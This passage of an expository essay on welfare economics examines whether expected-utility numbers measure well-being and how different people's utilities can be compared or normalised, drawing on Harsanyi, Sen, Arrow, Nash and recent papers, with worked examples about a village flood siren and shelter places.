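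Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate this point from what they call "Weymark's reminder", that expected utility is only a convenient way to write down a person's preferences. Squaring positive numbers keeps them in the same order, so the square of Ana's expected utility represents her ranking of lotteries equally well. If we squared Ben's too, the group's formula would add the square roots of the new numbers, and the group would still choose the low walls, because √25 + √25 = 10 and √64 + √1 = 9.

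If the new numbers, which are utility squared, measure well-being, a group that adds up their square roots is *prioritarian*, meaning that it gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. If utility itself measures well-being, a group making the same choices is utilitarian. The objection therefore challenges Harsanyi's claim that the group would be building the low walls because they produce the most well-being, but it doesn't refute his theorem or change what the group should build.

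### Harsanyi's reply: risks show how much people care

Harsanyi thought Sen's distinction was empty. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's complaint that we would be acting as good utilitarians while hiding it behind a "cumbersome camouflage". Greaves defends Harsanyi's conclusion but concedes that this reply misses Sen's point.

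Harsanyi also argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express the strength of a person's preferences. Ana, for example, considered a false alarm as bad as a 5% chance of a flood without warning. If she had minded the noise more, she would presumably have named a bigger risk. This is a sensible way to measure how much something matters to her, as long as her answer doesn't also depend on how she feels about taking risks.

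Suppose Ana refuses an even bet to win or lose £1,000. Harsanyi would infer that losing £1,000 would reduce her well-being by more than winning £1,000 would increase it. But perhaps the loss and the gain would affect her well-being equally, and she refuses because she dislikes putting her well-being at risk. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, treats utility as depending on both well-being and this dislike of risking it. Someone might even get more well-being from each extra pound than from the one before, and still refuse the bet because they strongly dislike risking their well-being.

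Harsanyi's reply assumes that people are neutral about risks to their well-being. We could test this if we had another measure of how strongly people want things. For example, Ana's choices between gambles imply that the step from a warned to an unwarned flood is nine times as big as the step from a quiet night to a false alarm. Suppose we asked her to compare the two steps directly, and she said the first was only five times as big. If she stood by both this answer and her choices after thinking about them, her utilities would seem to measure something besides strength of preference. Many economists would distrust her direct answer because none of her choices would confirm it. We could add an axiom that direct comparisons must agree with gambles, but Fleurbaey and Mongin reject this as begging the question.

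Dietrich replaces neutrality with a weaker assumption, that a person's attitude to risks in well-being stays constant. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units of well-being is as good as a certain 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a certain 2.4. This assumption would rule out the squares in the example of the walls. If Ana's well-being were her utility squared, an even chance of 1 or 64 would be as good to her as a certain 20.25. If 36 were added to both prizes, the certain amount that was as good would rise by about 44 instead of 36, so she would be less cautious when she was better off.

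Even if we assume that a person's caution is constant, many other relationships between utility and well-being remain possible, so we need further assumptions about how cautious the person is. The assumption of constant caution may also be false, since someone close to despair might well take fewer risks with their well-being than someone whose life is going well.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that people should maximise the expected value of their well-being, not of their money. *Bernoulli's hypothesis* is John Broome's name for the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected good. If the hypothesis is true, amounts of good are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, apart from rescaling, and Harsanyi's sums are sums of good after all.

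Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, accepts that expected utility theory doesn't by itself establish that choices between gambles show how well off a person is. He defends the hypothesis by bringing together the ways we weigh a gain in one possible future against a loss in another, one person's gain against another's loss, and a good year against a bad one in the same life. If a single set of numbers balances all of these correctly, it seems reasonable to treat them as amounts of good.

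For example, suppose a good, a middling and a bad year have utilities of 8, 5 and 1 for Ana, and that two middling years would be better for her than a good one and a bad one. Someone who thinks that her well-being is the square of her utility has to say that the good and bad years contain more well-being in total, 65 against 50, but that she would be better off with the two middling years. Neither caution nor fairness can explain this, because there is no risk and only one person is involved.

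The argument assumes that a life is as good as the sum of its parts, which is doubtful. Suppose Ana's next two years will each be good or bad, decided either by one coin toss for both years or by a separate toss for each. Each year has the same chance of being good either way, so the sum of expected yearly utilities is the same. But separate tosses cut the chance of two bad years from a half to a quarter, and many people would prefer them for that reason. If that preference is right, the goodness of a life isn't a sum over years, and Broome's case for a single scale is much weaker.

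Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examined arguments for Bernoulli's hypothesis that rely on the theory of measurement. He conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had noticed something he and Sen had ignored, that expected utility theory includes a way to *mix* options as well as rank them, since any two options can be the prizes in a lottery. Utilities that respect mixing are therefore less arbitrary than his earlier criticism suggested. But he denied that this is a compelling reason to use them when we decide what is good for people, and that seems right. Mixing explains why these utilities are convenient for lotteries, but we still need an argument that they measure well-being.

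Fleurbaey and Mongin argue less directly. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already knows how much well-being everyone has in each outcome and ranks sure outcomes by the total. They suppose this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. If people's situations vary enough, the amounts of well-being must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

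The flood wall example shows why. If well-being were utility squared, the utilitarian would rank each high wall above the low walls, and so would also rank a coin toss between the high walls above the low walls. But Ana and Ben both prefer the low walls, which give each of them an expected utility of 5, to the toss, which gives each of them 4.5. The utilitarian would therefore overrule them both, violating the Pareto condition.

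This is a good argument against utilitarians who keep the Pareto condition for lotteries while denying that utility measures well-being. It has less force against anyone else. A utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious might overrule their choices, and a prioritarian doesn't rank outcomes by total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen, not proving that utilitarianism is correct, and they recognise that rejecting Harsanyi's conditions avoids their conclusion. Their result also allows some people's well-being to count for more than others'.

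### Did "amount of well-being" have a precise meaning?

Greaves questions the objection's assumption that well-being already has a definite scale which utility might fail to match. A cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a door twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the width, but not if it means twice the volume. People can agree on which package is bigger without settling how to measure the difference. Greaves suggests that talk of well-being was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but several scales fitted what they said about *how much* better.

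If so, Harsanyi chose one of the available scales and then proved something about it, rather than mistaking one quantity for another. Physicists similarly made the word "mass" more precise when relativity showed that it could refer to two different quantities. Greaves thinks Harsanyi should have explained that he was choosing a scale.

The reply assumes that no other scale fits the ordinary meaning of well-being clearly better. Greaves considers some rivals. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever happens in the brain when people are happy. Both depend on uncertain claims about happiness, and neither guarantees that equal steps will be equally important. Two states might be many steps apart but hardly differ in how good they are. Utilities at least come from judgements about which risks are worth running, so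 they have some connection to importance. Greaves tentatively concludes that the term "well-being" was imprecise.

The strongest evidence against this view would be a rival scale that fits our judgements about well-being better than gambles do. For example, twins might feel the same in every situation and value the same things, though one is more cautious. On Harsanyi's scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between good and bad outcomes would differ between the twins. It would be more natural to say that the same things are equally good for both and that one worries more about risk. If we have many clear judgements like this, the meaning of well-being may be less open than Greaves thinks.

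Even if the definition of well-being is open, Sen is as free to choose one as Harsanyi is. He could define well-being as utility squared, and the same theorem would then support giving priority to the worse off. Greaves successfully defends Harsanyi against the charge of confusion, but this gives prioritarians no reason to adopt Harsanyi's definition.

### Getting what you want and being better off

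The dispute so far has been about the size of the gaps between outcomes. Their order is a separate question, because people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, use "utility" to mean how good a person's life is from their own point of view, and warn that it may not match the preferences of someone who is irrational, altruistic or badly informed.

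Railton's dehydrated traveller is badly informed and wants milk when he needs water. He will choose milk over water, and his choices between gambles will only show how strongly he wants milk. Squaring his utilities or taking their square roots won't help, because both still rank milk above water. Bernoulli's hypothesis doesn't help either, because it concerns which prospects are good for the traveller and could be true even though he is wrong about them.

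An altruistic person may prefer an option that is worse for them without making any mistake. Ana may prefer to give Ben the last place in the shelter even though she knows she would be better off taking it herself. As Dietrich notes, choices reveal a person's well-being only if the person is pursuing it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in a 2012 book that satisfying someone's preferences isn't the same as making them better off. In his view, preferences can still be good evidence of well-being when people are judging their own interests and know enough to judge them well. This explains why we normally let Ana decide how much a false alarm bothers her, but would hesitate to conclude that milk is good for the traveller just because he is thirsty for it.

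Some preferences are harder to assess because people have adapted to their circumstances. Suppose Eva spent years asking the council for an upstairs flat, where she would be safe from floods. The council kept refusing, and she eventually gave up. She now says truthfully that she would rather stay on the ground floor. Telling her about the flood risk may not change her mind, because she already knows about it. If we count only her present preference, moving her upstairs has no value, and the council's neglect looks harmless because its refusals led her to stop wanting the move.

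But we can't ignore every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances. Someone who can no longer ski and has come to love chess may be as well off as before. To tell this case from Eva's, we have to ask how the preference arose and what the person's life is like, and other people may have to judge whether the preference is a good guide to that person's interests. That judgement could be wrong too, and Eva might reasonably resent it.

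### What the four views need

The personal view does not require utility to measure well-being, because a person's choices can be consistent whatever they are trying to achieve. Keeney and Raiffa's supra decision maker can also combine Ana's and Ben's utilities simply because those utilities represent what Ana and Ben want. The question of whether utility measures well-being arises only if the supra decision maker wants to promote Ana's and Ben's well-being, as many public officials say they want to do for the people they serve.

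A disinterested judge doesn't need the claim either. When Cora rates errors in population figures, her answers show her own view of the errors, not how well off the residents are. Firth's ideal observer would know how each outcome affects everyone and wouldn't have to work it out from gambles. Campbell's benevolent observer does need to know amounts of well-being, because the observer's task is to promote it, but could learn them from something other than gambles. Giving people better information, as Railton proposed, would correct the traveller's preference for milk, but it wouldn't show whether his well-being equals his utility or the square of his utility.

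Harsanyi's impartial observer can rank policies without the claim, but needs it to say that the top-ranked policy has the highest average well-being. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Eva, silence had a slightly higher average utility than the siren. If each person's well-being were the square root of their utility, the siren would have the higher total expected well-being, about 12.7 compared with 12.2 for silence. An observer who adopts everyone's preferences would still choose silence, but could no longer defend it to Eva as the policy that does people the most good. If Eva's preferences have adapted to her circumstances, the observer also adopts those adapted preferences when imagining being her.

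The weighted sum depends on the claim only for some purposes. If the aim is to respect what people want, Harsanyi's theorem works with their utilities as they are, which is enough to answer Spencer's question about *preferences*. But Harsanyi also wanted to show that morality requires us to maximise total well-being. To show this, he needs either Bernoulli's hypothesis or Greaves's view that we may choose the scale, and he also needs people's preferences to match what is good for them.

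The case for the Pareto condition also depends on our aim. If Ana and Ben both prefer a policy because they make the same mistake about the river, a group that wants to respect their preferences has a reason to adopt it. A group that wants to make them better off has a reason to tell them about the mistake first, and perhaps to reject the policy if they don't listen.

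## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Even if Ana's and Ben's utilities measure how well off they are, we can't add them up until we know how Ana's unit compares with Ben's. At a forecast of 0.20, sounding the siren has an expected loss of 0.8 for Ana and 3.2 for Ben, while silence has an expected loss of 1.8 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben. The totals are 4.0 for the siren and 3.0 for silence, so the siren should stay off. If we divide Ben's losses by four, which changes none of his choices, the totals become 1.6 for the siren and 2.1 for silence, so the siren should sound.

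In the original units, Ana's loss is 1.0 higher with silence than with the siren, and Ben's is 2.0 lower. Let k be the weight of one unit of Ben's loss relative to one unit of Ana's. Silence is better if k is above 0.5 and the siren is better if it is below, but we can't determine which is true from their choices.

### Robbins and the compensation test

Early in the twentieth century, some economists argued for taxing the rich to help the poor because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The British economist Lionel Robbins attacked this argument in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). A person's choices can show that they value their hundredth pound more than their thousandth, but not that a poor person gains more from a pound than a rich person loses by giving it up. Robbins therefore thought this comparison between people was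 a value judgement, not a finding of economics.

Many later economists went further than Robbins and called comparisons of different people's utilities meaningless. Robbins did not, as even Mises Wire points out, though it is an outlet for the Austrian school, which would ban such comparisons from economics. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997 reprint), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". He described his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism that counted each person as one. But he also told the story of a high-caste Brahmin who, on hearing about Bentham's system, objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but did not think science could prove him wrong.

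Robbins was right that choices alone can't refute the Brahmin's claim. But we have other evidence about people's minds, such as what they say, how they behave when they are hurt, and how similar their bodies are. We use it to judge that a child with a burnt hand is in more pain than an adult with a paper cut. Someone who rejected all of it would have trouble explaining how they know that other people feel anything. The evidence is much weaker when the differences between people's feelings are small.

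Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, take it as given that some comparisons of well-being between people are true. In their example, Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets because he believes that a child will gain far more from a net than he will lose. They distinguish comparing *units*, the sizes of gains and losses, as Donald does, from comparing *levels*, or who is better off. Adding up losses for the siren requires comparing units, while Rawls's maximin rule only requires comparing levels.

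Many economists tried to manage without either. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy should count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose Ana would pay up to £60 to have the siren sound, and Ben would pay up to £80 to keep it silent. If Ben gives Ana £70, both prefer silence, and we don't need to compare their utilities. But the test counts silence as the better policy even if Ben keeps his money. Greaves and Lederman object that the test then does rely on a comparison, because it assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

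The answer can also change if we use a unit other than money. If an hour of free time is worth £10 to Ana and £40 to Ben, the siren is worth six hours to Ana and silence is worth two to Ben, so measuring in hours favours the siren. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that the ranking of two outcomes by total consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain in a market, can reverse in the same way if we measure the gains in a different good.

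Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, found that some economists agreed with Robbins that comparisons were value judgements but still used them as a basis for policy. Drakopoulos concluded that economists should stop applying Robbins's standard of science to collective decisions. One could also keep the standard and admit that policy advice needs value judgements, which seems closer to Robbins's own view.

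### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed what it costs to give up comparisons completely. In a 1951 book, which Manski quotes, Arrow wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's. He looked instead for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

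- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each member ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority voting, for example, can fail the first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Eva have to choose a building for the valley's flood shelter. Ana ranks the church first, the school second and the hall third. Ben's order is school, hall, church, and Eva's is hall, church, school. Two of the three prefer the church to the school, two prefer the school to the hall, and two prefer the hall to the church, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

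Giving points avoids the circle but fails the last condition. If only Ana and Ben vote, and each gives 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference, the school beats the church by 5 to 4. If Ben then hears that the hall has no heating and moves it to the bottom of his list, the school and the church tie at 5 each, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

Replacing rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if the units of each person's utility are still arbitrary. With only two options, we can rescale each person's utilities so that their preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, which removes all information about how much anyone cares. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it takes each person's preferences as fixed and doesn't determine how the weights on people's utilities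 should change if those preferences change.

Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to show how much information the last condition discards. Four children in a group of five would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. Four of the five prefer x, and the condition requires us to treat this choice like any other with a four-to-one majority.

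Adding utilities that are already in a common unit meets all four conditions, if we let the group's ranking of x and y depend on everyone's utilities for x and y and not just on how each person orders them. So we can read the theorem as a reason to look for ways to compare people's utilities, rather than as a proof that good group decisions are impossible. Manski notes that by 1978 Arrow himself was willing, at least for the purposes of one paper, to let measures of each person's satisfaction determine the social ranking.

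### Rough comparisons

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed *partial comparability*, a compromise between treating people's utilities as fully comparable and treating them as not comparable at all. Suppose Nero enjoyed the great fire of Rome. We can't say exactly how his pleasure compares with another Roman's misery, but only an absurd exchange rate between their utilities would make it outweigh the losses of everyone else in the city. Sen allowed a range of exchange rates between people's utilities. One option is better than another if it has the higher total utility at every rate in the range.

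For the siren, the total loss is 1 + 4k for a false alarm and 9 + 6k for a missed flood, so the valley should sound it when the forecast is above

(1 + 4k) / (10 + 10k).

Suppose we are confident only that k is between 0.25 and 1. The threshold is then between 0.16 and 0.25, so whatever k is, the siren should sound at any forecast above 0.25 and stay silent at any below 0.16. Without any comparison, we would have no answer for forecasts between 0.10 and 0.40, where Ana and Ben disagree, so even a very rough comparison settles more than two thirds of that range.

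Sen's method doesn't settle the case of a 0.20 forecast, but it usefully makes that clear. An agency that simply set k at 1 would be assuming the answer, perhaps without noticing. An agency using Sen's method still has to justify the ends of its range for k, and people who disagree about k may disagree about those too.

*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) develops a related idea, in which we can rank some pairs of mental and physical states but not others. Pivato argues that this also suits comparisons within a single life, since people's psychology can change greatly over the years. Ana may find it hard to say whether she is better off at 70 than at 20, but easy to say that she is better off than when she had pneumonia.

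### One ranking of lives for everyone

Harsanyi hoped to do better than rough comparisons. His impartial observer already measures Ana's and Ben's utilities in a common unit. He thought people's basic psychology was similar enough that every fully informed observer would arrive at the same unit, and by 1978 Arrow agreed.

Philosophers call preferences between being one person and being another *extended preferences*. Greaves and Lederman think these preferences make sense, though some have doubted it because one person could never be another. You can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though you will never have the choice, just as a sick person can prefer to be well when there is no cure.

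They object that people's extended preferences differ. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil has the opposite priority. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, and Neil would rather be the banker. They would still disagree if they knew what caused their tastes, for the reason Broome gave in his reply to Harsanyi.

Olga might even think that someone with a banker's tastes would be better off as an academic. She would then reject Harsanyi's assumption of acceptance, under which anyone imagining Neil's life adopts Neil's preferences about it. Greaves and Lederman show that, without acceptance, respecting everybody's preferences can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that Olga and Neil each prefer policy W to policy Z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under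 W, and would rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. If we respect all of these preferences, then

- Olga under W is better off than Olga under Z,
- Olga under Z is better off than Neil under W,
- Neil under W is better off than Neil under Z, and
- Neil under Z is better off than Olga under W,

which brings us back to where we started.

A defender can try to prevent this by requiring more of people's preferences before they count as rational and fully informed. One such requirement is that rational people's preferences never contradict the facts about who is better off. But then, whenever rational people disagree about two lives, neither life is better and the two are not equally good. In a country of any size, somebody will disagree about almost any pair of lives. If just one rational person thought education made life worse, we could no longer say that anyone with an education is better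 off than someone without one, other things being equal.

The defender could go further and say that rational people always agree. But on this theory one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and their preferences are rational only if they match the facts about which life is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics.

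We could instead accept that people's extended preferences differ and look for a rule that combines them. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) found that this leads to a problem much like Arrow's, and recommended giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Extended preferences* (Broome, 1998) drew a more radical conclusion. If preferences were the only source of information about well-being, we could never compare two people's well-being. Broome thought this absurd, so he rejected the idea that preferences are the only source.

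These objections are convincing against building one complete scale from preferences alone. They matter less to someone who thinks that well-being consists at least partly in something people share, such as pleasure, health or friendship. Ana's pain and Ben's could then be comparable because they are the same kind of thing, whatever Olga and Neil think about banking.

### The same range or the same spread

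Someone who wants to use only preferences can also fix the unit from the pattern of each person's own utilities, which economists call *normalisation*. We could count how many places apart two options are in a person's ranking, but the count depends on how finely we divide the options. If we split "shelter in the hall" into "shelter in the hall with tea" and "shelter in the hall with coffee", the gap between the options above and below it grows, although nobody's feelings have changed.

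The best-known method assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds up everyone's scores for each option. Economists call it *relative utilitarianism*. Peitler and Schlag credit Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens with axioms, published in 1999, that lead to this rule.

One of Peitler and Schlag's examples shows how normalising utilities can change a policy. A firm sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law allows it to charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If the law requires a single price, everyone pays $30. A person's normalised utility is 0 if the price is so high that they buy nothing, and 1 if the firm charges only what the product costs to make.

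| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students, normalised | Adults, normalised | Total, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Total surplus is higher with the single price, while the normalised total is higher with different prices. Normalising corrects for the adults' greater willingness to pay, which may only mean that they have more money. But they may also want the product more, and normalising treats it as equally important to a student who barely likes it and an adult who depends on it.

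In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) aim to give each person an "equal say". They prefer to do this by scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how far a person's utilities spread around their average. They developed the method mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

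Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on which one has the highest total utility. We can therefore measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If there are two options, we can plot a person's utilities as a point on a graph, where the points for indifferent people form a diagonal line. The straight-line distance from the person's point to this line is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, which is the square root of the variance. The same is true for any number of options, so giving everyone the same distance from indifference means giving them the same variance.

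This depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference on any one option instead of straight-line distance, the same argument leads to equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore add an argument from voting power. They imagine giving a person slightly more weight without knowing what anyone else wants, and ask how much this would improve the decision, on average, from that person's point of view. Under their assumptions, the improvement is the same for everyone only if all the variances are equal. If they instead count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, ignoring how much each change matters, they get a rule based on the average gap between two options.

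Equal ranges and equal variances can lead to different decisions. Suppose the valley has a grant for one of four projects:

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 |
| Footbridge | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Playground | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

Ana's and Ben's utilities both already range from 0 to 1, so if we scale by range, we add them as they are, and the footbridge has the highest total. But Ben's utilities are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with about 0.43 for Ana. To give both a standard deviation of 1, we multiply Ben's utilities by 2 and Ana's by about 2.35, and the flood gate wins.

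Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would say that equal ranges give too much influence to someone like Ben, who rates every option as either good or bad, with nothing in between. They may be right about influence, but we can't learn from either total whether the gate would save Ana's house or just keep her lawn dry.

People can also gain by lying under both methods. With equal ranges, Ana could turn the footbridge's win into a three-way tie by claiming that it is worth nothing to her. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator on the research, says that no such rule is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator or overrides unanimous preferences. The post also says that the search for a principled way to normalise utilities had, "in a certain sense", failed.

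### What goes on the list?

Normalised utilities depend on which options we include. Suppose we drop the car park, which neither Ana nor Ben wants. If we scale each person's utilities to have equal variances, the totals become 2.17 for the flood gate, 2.23 for the footbridge and 2.12 for the playground, so the footbridge now wins. If we scale them to have equal ranges, dropping the car park makes no difference, but dropping someone's best or worst option can.

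The problem is worse when there are only two options. Normalising Ana's and Ben's utilities for the siren and silence gives each of them 1 for one act and 0 for the other, so the acts always tie. With more people, the method becomes a majority vote. If we compare the three shelters two at a time and normalise afresh for each pair, we get the same cycle as before. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method of this kind can produce cycles if it uses only the options in the current decision. They prefer to measure the variance across all the decisions a person might face, although they admit that this would be much harder.

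Peitler and Schlag think some dependence on context is reasonable. They borrow Sen's example of a polite guest who won't take the last apple but will take one if there are two. They also point out that Arrow relied on two separate assumptions: that preferences about unavailable options don't matter, and that removing an available option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest. They weaken one assumption at a time and arrive at two rules, both of which use equal ranges. One rule measures each person's range over the options now available, and the other over every option possible in the setting.

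Under the rule for the whole setting, the siren should stay silent at a forecast of 0.20. In the utilities that the impartial observer used, an unwarned flood is 20 units worse than a quiet night for Ana and 15 units worse for Ben. Silence leaves Ana 1.0 unit worse off, which is 5% of her range, and Ben 2.0 units better off, which is about 13% of his. Equalising the variances of the same four outcomes gives the same answer.

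But suppose Ben's house stands under an unstable slope, and a landslide would be 60 units worse for him than a quiet night. If we put landslides on the list, Ben's range becomes 60, and the 2.0 he saves is only about 3% of it. Ana's range stays the same if the slide can't reach her and she is indifferent to it. Ben's sleep now counts for less because the list includes something worse for him, so the siren should sound, even though it has nothing to do with landslides.

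Peitler and Schlag's conditions allow this. The conditions require an extra option to make no difference if each person ranks it level with some lottery over the other options, but Ben ranks the landslide below all of them. Peitler and Schlag recommend the rule for the whole setting in public policy, and the rule for available options in bargaining, where people want a fair share of what they can achieve. They also warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. That seems right, but it applies to their own rule too, because someone has to decide whether landslides belong to the setting.

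### Multiplying the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that does without a common unit. It multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. For Ana and Ben, we choose the option with the highest value of

(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>) × (u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>),

where d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> are their utilities if they fail to agree. Dividing Ben's utilities by four divides every product by four, so the order stays the same.

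But we do need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which option scores higher. At a forecast of 0.20, the observer's table gives expected utilities of 22 for Ana and 20 for Ben with the siren, and 21 and 22 with silence. Each option's score is Ana's gain over the baseline multiplied by Ben's. Suppose that without an agreement they would each have to keep watch on the river, which is worth 20 to Ana but only 12 to Ben, who needs his sleep. The siren then scores 2 × 8 = 16 and silence scores 1 × 10 = 10. If the baseline is instead an unwarned flood, worth 5 to Ana and 10 to Ben, the siren scores 17 × 10 = 170 and silence scores 16 × 12 = 192.

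In a wage negotiation, the baseline is fairly clear, because the worker and the employer can each walk away. Ana and Ben can't walk away from the river, so their baseline is less clear. If the valley has never had a siren, we might take silence as the baseline, but then Ben could veto the siren because it would leave him worse off. In a town that already had a siren, the siren would be the baseline, and Ana could veto turning it off.

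Nash's rule also sets its own exchange rate between Ana's and Ben's utilities. Doubling Ana's gain always counts as much as doubling Ben's. So when Ana gains 2 and Ben gains 8, a small extra gain in Ana's units counts four times as much as the same number of Ben's. This may be a reasonable way to divide the benefits of a deal, but the rule would give the same answer if Ana were desperate and Ben comfortable, as long as their preferences and the baseline stayed the same.

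Peitler and Schlag object that the rule also breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If Ana and Ben both want the same bunk and the baseline is an empty bunk, giving it to either of them scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The axioms don't allow a lottery to be ranked above both of its possible outcomes.

### Can anyone discover the exchange rate?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list three possible purposes for a normalisation. It could be a claim about how strongly people really feel. It could be a way of being fair to people whose feelings differ, for example by stopping someone with very strong preferences from always getting their way. Or it could be a convention for reaching agreement if there is no fact about how their feelings compare. They don't choose between these purposes, and they disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing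 on how things really compare.

Normalisation is hard to believe as a claim about feelings. Some people are calm about almost everything and others are not, and we have no reason to think that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart, or that everyone's utilities have the same variance. Normalisation makes more sense as a rule of fairness or a convention, which the people of a valley could reasonably adopt, as they might adopt one vote per person. But they would then be *stipulating* a value for k, and Ben could ask for their reasons. The same would be true if they adopted Nash's rule.

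Harsanyi's ranking of lives would have been a discovery if people had shared it. Sen's method comes closest to discovering a comparison because it can use any kind of evidence, although it usually gives a range instead of a single number.

For the siren, the agency may only need to know whether k is above or below 0.5. Ben's loss from a false alarm is 4 in his units and Ana's is 1 in hers, so k is above 0.5 if a false alarm is more than twice as bad for Ben as for Ana. People can investigate whether it is. If Ana usually falls asleep again in ten minutes, while Ben lies awake until dawn and then has to drive the school bus, the siren should probably stay silent at a forecast of 0.20. If both lose about an hour's sleep and neither has to be up early, it should probably sound.

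## Must a group's preferences obey the rules for one person?

Both of Harsanyi's theorems assume that the social ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to add up Ana's and Ben's utilities, even if everyone agrees on the exchange rate between them. The axioms are plausible for Ana's private choices, since she makes them and gets all the results. A group differs in two ways that might matter. It may care how it treats its members as well as what they end up with, and its members may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want.

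### Naming a winner or tossing a coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the assumption with an example like the one where Ana and Ben equally want the last place in the shelter. If the place is worth 1 to each of them, the expected total is 1 whether the warden names Ana or tosses a fair coin, so an equally weighted sum ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the warden should toss the coin because this gives Ben a "fair shake".

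Diamond's preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if giving Ana the place is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then giving Ben half of her chance makes no difference, so the toss is exactly as good as naming her.

Many people share Diamond's view. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a sailor who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, which would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the point about partiality, because a coin is useful if the warden might favour a friend. He and Diamond disagree about whether the coin is still better when nobody suspects the warden of favouritism.

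Harsanyi answered in 1975 that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Sen replied that this begged the question, since they were arguing about what rationality requires. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) also mentions an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than give it to either child directly. The mother is a single person and doesn't seem irrational, so the problem may come from distributing things among other people, whether a group or an individual does it.

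### Is unfairness part of the outcome?

John Broome thought that we could keep both the axioms and the preference for a coin toss if we described the outcomes fully. Ben has no bed if he loses a fair toss, but if the warden simply names Ana, Ben has no bed and the warden has also treated him unfairly. Suppose this unfairness is worth −0.2 to Ben. The weighted sum is then 0.8 for naming Ana and still 1 for the toss, so the toss ranks higher.

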